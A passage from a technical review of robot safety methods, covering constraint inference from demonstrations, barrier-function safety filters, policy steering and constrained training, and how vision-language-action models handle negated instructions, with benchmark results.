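This is convenient if the robot moves exactly as the demonstrator did, because a safety filter needs the larger set anyway. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to build the kind of function such filters use. But a quick robot using a constraint inferred from a slower robot's demonstrations will avoid places from which it could easily turn away. Qadri and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations from machines of different agility and forbidding only the states that all of them avoided, but they leave this to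 future work.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

Where a person would go without a prohibition depends on the task. If the task is to move a mug from left to right and only 1% of unrestricted paths enter the far corner, five demonstrations that avoid the corner favor a prohibition there by only about 1.05 to 1. If the next task is to put a plate near that corner and half of the unrestricted paths cross it, five demonstrations that avoid it favor a prohibition by 32 to 1.

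The robot can also request demonstrations of useful tasks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) keep a running estimate of the forbidden region and use it to choose the next start and goal. In simulations and hardware experiments, including a task with a seven-joint arm, this gave more accurate results than choosing them at random.

Combining tasks works only if the prohibition applies to all of them. Suppose a person carries coffee around the laptop ten times and then a dry sponge straight over it. If the software records only positions, it infers from the sponge's path that the space above the laptop is allowed, and it loses the ban on carrying coffee there. The recorded state therefore has to include what the gripper is holding.

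### When a preference looks like a prohibition

All of the ratios above depend on the robot knowing the cost of each path to the person. Suppose the person finds it awkward to steer the arm over the vase, so the straight route has a cost of 6, while the detour still has a cost of 3. They would then take the detour 95% of the time even without a prohibition, so one detour would favor a prohibition by only 1.05 to 1. A robot that assigns the straight route a cost of 0 would still compute 21 to 1. More recordings of the same task would only make the robot more confident in its mistake. After ten detours, it would compute more than ten trillion to 1, when the correct figure is about 1.6 to 1.

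Chou and colleagues recognise this problem and avoid it by assuming the cost function is known. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same assumption as part of the standard framework. Qiu and colleagues tested a version that estimates the cost together with the prohibition, and it recovered the obstacle's clearance to within about 1 cm. However, it could combine only three costs, two measures of movement and the distance from the goal, and none of these could represent a dislike of passing near the obstacle.

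A more useful test is to raise the cost of the detour. If a large box on the table raises it to 12, a person who merely finds the straight route awkward will go around only about once in 400 attempts. If they still go around, a prohibition is much more plausible, although an even stronger preference would also explain it. Mistaking a preference for a hard constraint may do little harm while the detour is open, because the robot only travels further than it has to. But if something blocks the detour, the robot will refuse the task.

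### Failed demonstrations and corrections

People also break their own rules. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't infer a prohibition that even one demonstration violates, so someone must first remove the demonstrations that violate it. Alternatively, the probabilities can allow for lapses. If people who accept the ban on carrying the mug over the vase still carry it there 1% of the time, then five detours and one lapse favour the ban by about 40,000 to 1, using the original costs of 0 and 3. Without that allowance, the single lapse would rule out the ban.

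Two other methods relax the requirement. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) estimate both the constraint and the demonstrator's tolerance for risk in systems with uncertain outcomes. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers constraints that limit the expected amount of violation without ruling it out, and its tests include recorded highway driving.

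A recording labelled as a failure provides evidence missing from safe demonstrations, because it shows the robot in a forbidden state. It can help distinguish a broken vase from one about to break. But a label for the whole run doesn't identify the moment of failure. If the run crossed 20 cells of unknown status, the label rules out only one of about a million possible combinations, the one in which all 20 are allowed. If earlier safe demonstrations had cleared 19 of those cells, the same label would identify the forbidden one.

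A correction can narrow down when a violation occurred. If a person presses a stop button half a second after the arm enters a forbidden region at 20 cm per second, the arm has moved 10 cm. With cells 2 cm wide, the violation lies somewhere in the last five or so cells. If the person instead pushes the arm onto another path, the robot gets both a rejected stretch and an acceptable replacement. This is much like the method of Chou and colleagues, which compares a path that scores better on the task objective with the demonstration.

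Corrections can be ambiguous too. If a nervous person stops the arm well before it reaches the vase, the inferred forbidden region will be too large. A person may also push the arm onto another path only because it is quicker. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines occasional human feedback with conformal calibration.

### Erring on the side of caution

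A robot doesn't need to identify the exact forbidden set if it stays out of every place that might be forbidden. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) classifies a state as guaranteed safe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations allows it, and as guaranteed unsafe only if every such constraint forbids it. A robot that enters only guaranteed safe states will never violate the true prohibition, provided that prohibition is among the constraints considered.

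In the 5-by-5 grid, this would rule out at most one safe cell, because only two cells are in doubt and at least one of them is forbidden. A few demonstrations cover a much smaller share of a real table. If the table has 1,000 cells, of which 50 are forbidden and 200 appear in demonstrations, a robot that uses only the demonstrated cells avoids 750 of the 950 safe ones, or 79%.

Staying close to the demonstrations can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, a policy trained to imitate the expert violated constraints only 0.1% of the time, but it reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points.

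An inferred rule can forbid many harmless actions, as a car simulation by Qiu and colleagues illustrates. A comparison method that imitates movements avoided the obstacle in 99.7% of runs but kept the inferred clearance in only 18.4%. In at least 81% of runs, therefore, the car passed the obstacle safely but closer than the rule allowed, and a safety filter enforcing that clearance would have intervened.

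## Holding a learned policy to a keep-out constraint

A planner can check its candidate paths against a forbidden region, whether a person drew it or software inferred it. A learned policy usually has no such step, because it outputs its next few actions directly. To hold it to a prohibition, engineers can correct the actions it outputs, steer the process that generates them, or train the policy differently.

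### Why stating the prohibition is not enough

Imitation training adjusts a policy's internal numbers $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,l)$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image at time $t$, $l$ the instruction, and $a_t$ the demonstrator's action. Every term rewards copying an action that worked, and none penalises entering a forbidden region. If no training instruction contained a prohibition, the policy never learned to move differently in response to "keep away from the vase" or a red outline around the vase. The policy may still go around the vase if demonstrators went around similar objects, but it would probably have done so without the prohibition.

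Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, tested this with software that generates grasps for a simulated robot hand, using instructions such as grasping a mug by the handle without touching its body. Two existing generators touched the forbidden part in 55.3% and 57.9% of cases. The training data contained almost no instructions to avoid anything, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the generators learned to treat every part an instruction mentions as a part to touch. Generators that ignore the prohibition could also produce these figures, because the test forbids only parts that some of the reference grasps touch.

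### Correcting the action

One remedy is to leave the policy alone and add a safety filter. One type of filter uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is allowed, zero on the boundary of the forbidden region and negative inside it. The robot may take an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=kh$ with a constant rate $k$.

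In one dimension, $h$ can be the distance to the boundary. The condition then caps the approach speed at $k$ times that distance. With $k$ at 1 per second, a gripper 10 cm from the boundary may approach at up to 10 cm/s, and one 2 cm away at up to 2 cm/s. The cap is zero at the boundary. A gripper that always moves at the cap takes 1.6 seconds to go from 10 cm to 2 cm and another 1.6 seconds to get to 0.4 cm, and it never reaches the boundary.

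When the policy proposes an action $u_{\text{policy}}$ that breaks the condition, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to it:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a flat boundary and the policy moves it 30 cm/s along the boundary and 20 cm/s toward it. The filter keeps the motion along the boundary and cuts the approach speed to 10 cm/s, so the gripper slides along the region. Filters on learned latents work similarly but use a learned value, whereas this one needs a formula for $h$, which requires knowing where the region is.

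The filter corrects only the current action and doesn't search for a route. If the policy keeps heading straight for the vase, the corrected motion shrinks until the arm practically stops, even if there is a clear way around. Khatib's arm got stuck in the same way. If no safe route exists, stopping is the right result. Standing still always satisfies the condition for a region that doesn't move, because $h$ stays the same, but it may not if somebody pushes the laptop toward the arm.

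### AEGIS and the SafeLIBERO tests

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to the actions of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ without retraining the model. A vision-language model reads the task instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object, and depth data from two cameras locate points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid, about 12 by 24 by 22 cm, represents the gripper, and $h$ measures the gap between the two. With the rate $k$ set to 10 per second, a gripper 2 cm away may approach at up to 20 cm/s. Each correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time the VLA needs to choose an action.

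To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated manipulation tasks with everyday objects added as obstacles. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it blocking the path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 runs.

| Policy | Motions allowed | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Shifting only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
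| $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | Shifting only | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Shifting and turning | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | Shifting and turning | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter also raised the completion rate, because the unfiltered policy often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target. Completion fell only on the suite of long tasks with turning allowed, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that corrections can move the arm into positions that are rare in the training recordings, such as unusual heights, where the policy may behave erratically and fail to return to the task.

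With turning allowed, almost a third of runs still had a collision, although a theorem in the paper guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the software has picked the right obstacle and that the two ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions and to other parts of the arm, which AEGIS doesn't check. They don't count the collisions from each cause.

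A household robot would often run into these limits. Discarding the farthest fifth of the points could leave out the flowers in a vase. A mug that sticks out of the gripper's fixed ellipsoid is unprotected. AEGIS also handles only one obstacle, so a second fragile object has no protection. *VLPSA* (2026) aims at safety for the robot's full body.

The completion rate also includes runs with collisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists AEGIS results by scenario. In one scenario, the robot completed the task in 92% of runs but avoided collisions in only 32%, so in at least 60% of runs it hit something and still completed the task. It had no collisions in two other scenarios from the same suite. Tests on a real arm covered two tasks at two levels of difficulty, with video comparisons but no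 published rates.

### Regions that depend on what the robot holds

An ellipsoid around a laptop doesn't cover the air above it, so Brunke and colleagues define barrier functions for spatial relations as well as for solid objects. Their software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 images with depth data. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about one object at a time, for example about whether holding a cup of water above the laptop is unsafe. If the answer is yes, the software copies the laptop's surface points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The filter keeps the gripper out of that shape and prevents collisions with objects and between parts of the arm.

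In the main test, people remotely steered a real robot arm through three scenes with different objects in its gripper. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it broke at least one rule in 59.4% of time steps without a filter, 41.9% with a filter for collisions and joint limits only, and 0% with the full filter. With the full filter, it also broke no rules in the other seven combinations of scene and object.

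To keep a cup upright, the filter uses a weighted penalty for tilting instead of a hard constraint. Brunke and colleagues chose the penalty to reduce the chance that no action would satisfy all the rules. The penalty cut the median rotation speed by 75%, but a strong enough command could still tilt the cup. To make the filter more cautious near a sensitive object, they change $\alpha$. In one demonstration, they replaced $h^2$ with $h^2/4$, which allows only a quarter of the approach rate at the same value of $h$.

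The filter assumes that nothing in the scene moves unless the robot moves it, and that the shapes of the robot and its load are known. Like the planner of Lee and colleagues, it checks only the gripper's position against the space above the laptop. Brunke and colleagues also applied the filter to learned policies in a kitchen where, for example, it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. In such a case the prohibition rules out the goal itself, so the robot should not complete the task. They report how close the arm came to breaking each rule, but not how often these policies completed their tasks.

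The same filter can improve the demonstrations from which a policy learns. When people moved a bottle by remote control, the filter reduced rule violations from 5% to zero and slightly increased completed runs per hour, from 120 to 132. A policy trained on recordings made with the filter would have safer examples to copy, but it would still need a filter for keep-out regions that weren't in the recordings.

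### Steering the sampling

Some policies produce a short stretch of motion by denoising, which turns random numbers into usable actions over many small steps. *VG-Steer* (2026) explains that engineers can steer such a policy, without retraining it, by shifting each step in the direction that improves an additional objective.

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024), a project from MIT and NVIDIA, lets people provide this objective by clicking on a point in the camera image, tracing a path, or pushing the arm. A click favours motions that stay close to the point on average, a trace favours motions that follow the path, and a push replaces the first part of the planned motion. All three show the robot where to go. *RoboPrompt* (2026), which steers $\pi_{0.5}$ and other policies, similarly accepts traces, target points and rough directions. Reversing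 the click objective would drive the arm ever farther from the vase, so a keep-out region needs a penalty that falls to zero at a chosen distance.

Even with a suitable penalty, steering lowers the rate of violations without excluding them. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy produces motion $\tau$, and $\xi(\tau)$ the penalty for it. Ideal steering would draw motions with probability

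$$p^*(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\,e^{-\xi(\tau)}$$

If every motion through the region has a penalty of 3 and all others have none, steering multiplies the weight of the forbidden motions by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. A policy that would have entered the region 60% of the time then enters it about 7% of the time. But a policy that would have entered it 99% of the time still does so 83% of the time, because only 1% of its original motions were permitted.

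In theory, an infinite penalty would remove the forbidden motions. However, a penalty that jumps from zero to infinity at the boundary has no slope on either side, so it wouldn't give the denoising steps a direction to move in. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) analyses a related form of steering that reweights samples by positive factors, and notes that practical systems generally have to approximate the ideal process. The actual violation rate can therefore be higher than the formula predicts.

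Steering can also interfere with what the policy learned from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues measured how often a robot in a real toy kitchen switched to the action a person wanted. They also measured how often it completed an action in a valid order, such as opening the microwave before putting a bowl in.

| Method | Did what the person wanted | Succeeded in a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% |
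| Click, simple guidance | 37% | 82% |
| Click, repeated sampling | 71% | 73% |
| Push on the arm | 89% | 37% |

Simple guidance can produce a compromise between what the person asked for and what the policy learned, and the resulting motion may resemble nothing in the demonstrations. Repeated sampling denoises several times at each noise level, which brings the result closer to motions that satisfy both. In a simulated maze, the traces people used to steer the robot sometimes ran through walls. The robot hit a wall in 1% of its motions without steering, 6% with simple guidance and 1% with repeated sampling. But the policy had learned from 4 million steps of collision-free movement in that maze, and it would have no such training data for a newly placed object, such as a vase on a table.

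These methods require little perception. Locating a click or trace in space takes a depth reading, and the policy supplies the rest. The objectives for clicks and traces apply only to a sequence of positions, so they would not directly constrain the robot's elbow or a load it carries.

### Grasps that avoid part of an object

The grasping method of Kim and colleagues steers away from something. A language model splits the instruction into the part to grasp and the part to avoid, and a second model finds the forbidden part on a 3D scan of the object. The generator then denoises 16 candidate grasps at once. At each step, it estimates where the fingers will eventually touch the object:

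$$\hat x_c=x_c+(1-t)\,v_c$$

Here $x_c$ holds the current contact points, $v_c$ is the direction in which denoising is moving them, and $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished grasp. If an estimate comes within 5 cm of the forbidden part, the software also computes the direction denoising would take if the instruction were to grasp that part. It pushes the candidate away from that direction, but removes any component of the push that would work directly for or against the wanted grasp. Twice during denoising, it discards unpromising candidates and duplicates better ones. At the end, it checks the shape of the whole hand and chooses one grasp.

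| Method | Grasps that touched the forbidden part |
|---|---|
| Existing generator, original instruction | 57.9% |
| Existing generator, instruction split, best of 16 | 29.9% |
| New generator, instruction split, best of 16 | 19.6% |
| New generator with steering | 17.2% |

Most of the improvement came from splitting the instruction, choosing among 16 grasps and using a better generator. Steering contributed only the last 2.4 percentage points. Making the push four times as strong raised the violation rate to 18.7%. The push alone also made grasps less stable, and the share that were both stable and free of violations fell from 38.3% to 31.0%. That share recovered to 38.7% when the software also discarded and duplicated candidates.

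If none of the 16 grasps keeps enough distance from the forbidden part, the software gradually reduces the required distance and returns the grasp that violates the rule least. A barrier filter would stop the hand instead. The test never measures this fallback directly, because it includes only objects with at least one reference grasp that avoids the forbidden part. The final check covers the whole hand but not the forearm or the hand's approach to the object. All these results come from simulation.

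English and colleagues steer a VLA with stricter constraints, which they build into its denoising. Across eight SafeLIBERO scenarios, their robot avoided collisions in 84.0% of runs on average, compared with 74.8% for AEGIS, though in one scenario it still collided in more than half of the runs. It completed 85.8% of tasks, compared with 80.3% for AEGIS, but these completion rates are not directly comparable because it took about 306 steps on average, and Hu and colleagues stopped runs on these scenarios after 300.

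### Training with constraint costs

Engineers can also make avoidance part of what the policy learns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a simulated mobile robot by trial and error to find and pick up objects. They treated each type of violation $i$ as a cost $c_i$ with its own limit $b_i$:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le b_i$$

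$J$ is the expected task reward, and $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. During training, the algorithm adjusts a penalty weight for each cost, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit. The policy completed fewer tasks with the best fixed weights that met the same limit.

This constraint is weaker than a barrier filter's because it limits an average, and the limit isn't zero. Zhang and colleagues set the limit to 20% of the cost that a policy trained only for task success ended up with. In the search task that cost was about 11.6, so the limit was about 2.3. If we ignore $\gamma$, a robot that had 99 runs with no violations and then one with 230 would meet it.

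| Task | Success, task training only | Success, with cost limits | Cost, task training only | Cost, with cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly in each. But the policy still averaged about eight violations per run in the hardest task, so the constraint was far from working as a prohibition.

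This approach fixes the prohibitions before the robot reaches the user. The costs cover five types of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that have left the camera's view, groups of fragile objects, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. A user who wants the robot to stay off the left half of the table today can't add this to the costs without another round of training, and the original training took 15 to 25 million steps. The policy's cost also depends on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the search policy in single rooms without these hazards, its cost was 5.01, nearly three times that of the original policy.

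Because the policy has no separate map of forbidden regions, it has to recognise each hazard in its camera images. Changes in colours, lighting and materials raised the average cost on the search task by about 1.1. The simulator's definition of a violation determines which parts of the robot the training covers. In principle, these can include the elbow and the load, which AEGIS leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the robot tasks that it could almost never complete. The policy trained only for task success kept colliding with things, at an average cost of 71.68. With cost limits, the average was 2.20, and the robot often explored for a while and then largely stopped moving. This is sensible, but nothing enforces the learned behaviour.

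Newer methods try to reduce the remaining violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates which states still allow the robot to stay safe, and pursues the task only in those states during training. It reports a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA on average across five sets of tests. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a video world model, where collisions cause no physical damage.

### A correct region and the user's intent

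Of these approaches, only the barrier filter comes with a proof that the robot will stay out of a region. The proof assumes that the software put the region in the right place and that the person wanted that region.

The 0% violation rate that Brunke and colleagues report covers only the rules the filter received. They separately tested whether GPT-4o produces the right rules by comparing its output with more than 50 rules written in advance. When they asked about one object and relation at a time, GPT-4o produced 99% of the expected rules, but only 60% of the rules it produced were expected. When they asked for everything at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. They had adjusted the questions until the answers on their validation data were accurate enough, so results in a new home could be worse.

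An unnecessary rule makes the robot take detours or stop for no apparent reason, while a missing rule leaves something unprotected without the filter reporting a violation. Even with a 99% chance of finding each rule, the chance of finding all ten rules a home needs is only about 90% if the errors are independent.

In AEGIS, a vision-language model chooses an obstacle based on the task, and the person doesn't state a prohibition. If a milk carton and a vase both stand near the path, the model may choose the carton, and the guarantee then doesn't cover the vase.

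However, the person, rather than a language model, could choose the region that a barrier filter protects by drawing a column around the laptop. Engineers could then compute $h$ from that column, and the remaining errors would come from the drawing, the depth data and the choice of height.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a design in which language models translate a person's instructions into formal rules about once a second, while a much faster loop corrects the robot's actions. The barrier guarantee applies only to the fast loop. If the language models translate "keep the coffee away from my laptop" into a rule about the wrong laptop, the fast loop will reliably protect that laptop and let the coffee pass over the person's own.

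## Prohibitions given in words

"Keep the coffee away from my laptop" states a prohibition directly, without the agreed symbol that a picture would need. Language can also express conditions and generalisations that are hard to draw. Suppose somebody tells a robot, "Don't touch any glass unless it's empty." The failure set is then

$$\mathcal F=\{s:\ \text{in } s \text{ the robot touches some glass } g, \text{ and } g \text{ is not empty}\}$$

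The word "any" covers every glass in the home, including one that a guest puts on the table an hour later, while an outline on a camera image covers only the glasses inside it. "Unless" adds an exception that depends on the state of each glass, so nobody has to redraw anything when a guest finishes a drink. Words can also refer to things out of view. A user can say "Don't open the cupboard under the sink" while the robot is still in the hall, when the cupboard isn't in its camera image to click on.

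Language specifies a boundary less precisely, since "away from my laptop" could mean 10 cm or a metre. A more serious problem is that a robot may act the same way with or without the word "not" in its instruction.

### Forbidding a whole task

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested whether OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, follows negated instructions. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so only the instruction determines which task the robot does. They added a negation to the instruction, as in "do not put the bowl on the stove", and counted how often the robot did the forbidden task.

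| Phrasing | Forbidden task carried out |
|---|---|
| "not" | 27 of 30 runs |
| "do not" | 27 of 30 |
| "don't" | 12 of 20 |
| "never" | 13 of 20 |
| "you must not" | 16 of 20 |

The total is 95 of 120 runs, or 79%. With ordinary instructions, the robot completed the requested task 78% of the time. In 92 cases with matching tasks and starting states, it did the task 81 times when told to and 76 times when told not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

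In the other 25 runs, the robot completed no task. These runs count as obedient because the robot did nothing prohibited, but they are weak evidence that the negation worked. The robot also got stuck in all 79 of its failures with ordinary instructions. The counts for "don't", "never" and "you must not" may be lower only because unfamiliar wording made the robot get stuck more often.

Srivastava and Aqlan also examined the model's internal numbers and found that the word "not" changes them but doesn't remove the prohibited task as the goal. A simple formula fitted to these numbers distinguished "not" from a neutral insertion of the same length with perfect accuracy in an early layer and 76% accuracy in a late one. A second formula estimated which task the robot was pursuing. Its estimate for a task was at least 0.73 through most of the model's layers, whether the instruction was to do the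 task, to "please" do it, or not to do it. When the instruction was for a different task, the estimate fell to 0.05 or less.

The sentence about the bowl and the stove contains the prohibition, but OpenVLA didn't act on it. Goal images have a different problem, because they leave the prohibition out. A format that can't express a prohibition has to be extended or replaced. If the format can express it but the policy doesn't follow it, engineers have to train the policy differently or enforce the prohibition with other software.

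The test was limited to one model in one simulated scene, and that model had been fine-tuned on ten instructions, none of which contained a negation. Each prohibition also ruled out a whole task without specifying another, so the robot could obey only by standing still or by doing something nobody had asked for.

Standing still may be hard for these policies in any case. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six models empty, nonsensical and infeasible instructions in the same simulated tasks. Adding "if no task is given do not move" did not stop the robot with any of them. A check outside the policy held the robot still when the first planned motion was nearly the same as for an empty instruction. This worked on inputs without a task for five of the six models.

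Software that monitors a robot for failures is little help, because the robot does the forbidden task competently. A monitor based on how uncertain OpenVLA was about its actions flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs. A monitor based on the estimated goal flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but also all 25 runs in which the robot completed nothing. It did no better than an alarm that goes off whenever the instruction contains "not". Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that systems built on a model like OpenVLA should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction.

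### Negation next to a goal

People often forbid one thing while asking for another. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added negations about irrelevant objects to instructions for simulated pick-and-place tasks. A policy could ignore the negation and still succeed, because the requested task stayed the same, but success fell from 46.5% to 22.2% for $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, and from 27.7% to 14.2% for another VLA, Magma. A third, SpatialVLA, stayed at 22.9%. Training $\pi_0$ on paraphrased instructions raised its success, but negation still lowered it from 55.2% to 33.0%.

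These averages probably include the effect of extra objects as well as the effect of the wording. In one of the four tasks, the robot had to put a carton of orange juice on a plate. With no orange in the scene, $\pi_0$ never moved the wrong object. With the negated instruction, it did so in 78% of runs. But the scene for that instruction presumably also contained an orange, and the results for an orange without any negation are just as bad:

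| Policy | Wrong object moved, orange added | Wrong object moved, negated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | 78% | 78% |
| $\pi_0$, without its earlier robot training | 74% | 60% |
| SpatialVLA | 50% | 63% |
| Magma | 50% | 21% |

If the scenes match, the negation did not make the fine-tuned $\pi_0$ any less likely to pick up the orange. Magma made fewer mistakes with the negated instruction. Its training included ordinary image-and-text tasks as well as robot data, which may have preserved more of its ability to understand language, but a single task can't establish that. In the other three tasks, the fine-tuned $\pi_0$ moved a wrong object in at most 7% of runs, so the longer instruction mainly made it worse at completing those tasks.

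### NegaBench and NegaAlign

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built NegaBench, a simulated benchmark in which the robot has to act differently to obey the negation. Its ten scenarios cover five kinds of exclusion: an object ("place any food except the chips on the plate"), an attribute (a drink "that is not red"), the result of a comparison (any cup but the nearest), a destination (not into the box), or several of these at once. A run succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion.

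After training on ordinary instructions alone, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 92.77% of ordinary instructions but only 2.60% of negated ones, far worse than chance. A robot that ignored the restriction and picked at random between a forbidden red drink and a permitted green one would pick the green one half the time. In the attribute category, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 0.5% of runs. It probably chose the forbidden object because the instruction mentions it, as Kim and colleagues suspected of their grasp generators.

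The remedy, NegaAlign, uses the engineers' existing demonstrations. For each negated instruction, they first list the ordinary instructions that would satisfy it and the one it excludes. "Any food except the chips" permits the instructions for the fries and the hamburger and excludes the one for the chips. The software then takes an image from a demonstration of a permitted task, such as placing the fries, and runs the model on it with different instructions. The unmodified model receives the permitted and the excluded instruction, while a copy with extra layers receives the permitted and the negated one.

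The extra layers change how the model represents the instruction. A model of this kind splits text and images into small units called tokens and describes each with a list of numbers. An inserted layer compresses the instruction into two short codes, one for its content and one for whether it is negated. From the content code, it predicts what a permitted instruction would look like, and works out a correction $\Delta h_t$ for each instruction token $h_t$:

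$$\tilde h_t=h_t+g\,\Delta h_t$$

The gate $g$ comes from the other code and lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes it toward 1 for negated instructions and toward 0 for ordinary ones, so that ordinary instructions pass through almost unchanged.

NegaAlign aligns the image tokens as well as the words, because the words affect the robot's actions mostly through the image. When Li and colleagues blocked the instruction from directly reaching the action-generating part of the model in the deeper layers, the robot's actions still differed between permitted and excluded instructions. The difference disappeared when they blocked the instruction from reaching the image tokens. NegaAlign compares the unmodified model's image tokens under the two kinds of instruction and selects those that differ most, which tend to lie on the objects in question. It then trains the inserted layers so that these tokens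 look the same under "any food except the chips" as under the instruction for the fries.

| Version of $\pi_{0.5}$ | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary instructions | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| Same, with a separate model rewriting instructions | 71.58% | 55.70% |
| Same, with NegaAlign | 92.51% | 88.45% |
| Also trained on negated demonstrations | 91.41% | 88.60% |

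NegaAlign matched full training on negated demonstrations and took 4.6 hours instead of about 180. Without the image alignment, success on negated instructions fell to 21.35%. Keeping the alignment but replacing the gated layer with an ungated one gave 86.65% on negated instructions, but success on ordinary instructions dropped to 40.52%. NegaAlign helped two other policies less, raising success on negated instructions from 1.05% to 57.75% for GR00T and from 15.40% to 63.30% for $\pi_0$.

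The second row of the table tests a simpler method, in which Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, looks at the scene and rewrites each instruction without the negation before $\pi_{0.5}$ receives it. For attributes, 94% of runs succeeded, because "not red" is easy to rewrite as "green", but for comparisons only 25.5% did. Some rewrites lost the prohibition, as when "place any food except the chips on the plate" became "place any food on the plate". A larger model might make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment didn't include one.

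On a real robot arm, success on negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%.

| Exclusion | $\pi_{0.5}$ | With NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave a bowl, but not the steel one | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Put everything away except the diamond | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Put clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Serve meat and vegetables without mixing them | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
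| Hand over tableware, but not the knife | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

The adapted robot still failed in 13 of the 50 knife runs. The counts don't separate handing over the knife from dropping the spoon, although one mistake is much more dangerous than the other. When an instruction asked for the knife directly, the robot handed it over in 21 of 25 runs, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid knives.

Li and colleagues adapted a policy to "a given set of target negated instructions", 13 in simulation and five on the real arm. They then tested the real arm on the same five instructions. A policy could do well on such a test by learning that "not the nearest" cup means the farthest one, without learning what "not" means in other sentences. The 88% figures therefore don't show how the robot would respond to a prohibition it wasn't trained on.

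### Excluding an object and keeping out of a region

Most of these instructions restrict a choice. The knife instruction limits only which object the robot hands over, so a robot that shoves the knife aside while reaching for the spoon still complies if it then hands over the spoon. A keep-out region limits the whole motion. If the region is the space above a laptop, a robot that carries coffee through it for half a second has broken the rule, even if it delivers the right cup to the right place.

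NegaAlign steers the policy toward a task it already knows. To handle "move the mug to the right, but not over the vase" this way, engineers would need demonstrations of going around the vase, and the correct detour changes whenever the vase is moved. Rewriting the instruction has a similar limit, because "not over the vase" has no single positive equivalent. The prohibitions Srivastava and Aqlan tested ruled out whole tasks and never restricted how the robot did one.

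The two kinds of prohibition can also differ in how long they last. "Not the knife" applies to one request. A person who tells the robot once to keep off the rug usually expects it to do so during every later task, so the system has to keep the rule when new instructions arrive.

### Turning words into a region

A robot can store a verbal prohibition as a region. VoxPoser turns a conversational warning about a vase into a soft penalty. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead adds the region to the failure set of a safety filter. Its experiments used wheeled robots and commands such as "Avoid the free weights area" and "Don't drive over the rug".

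A detector receives the current camera image and all the commands so far, and draws boxes $B$ around the things they describe. The software uses depth data to project the boxes onto the floor, and adds the result to the failure set:

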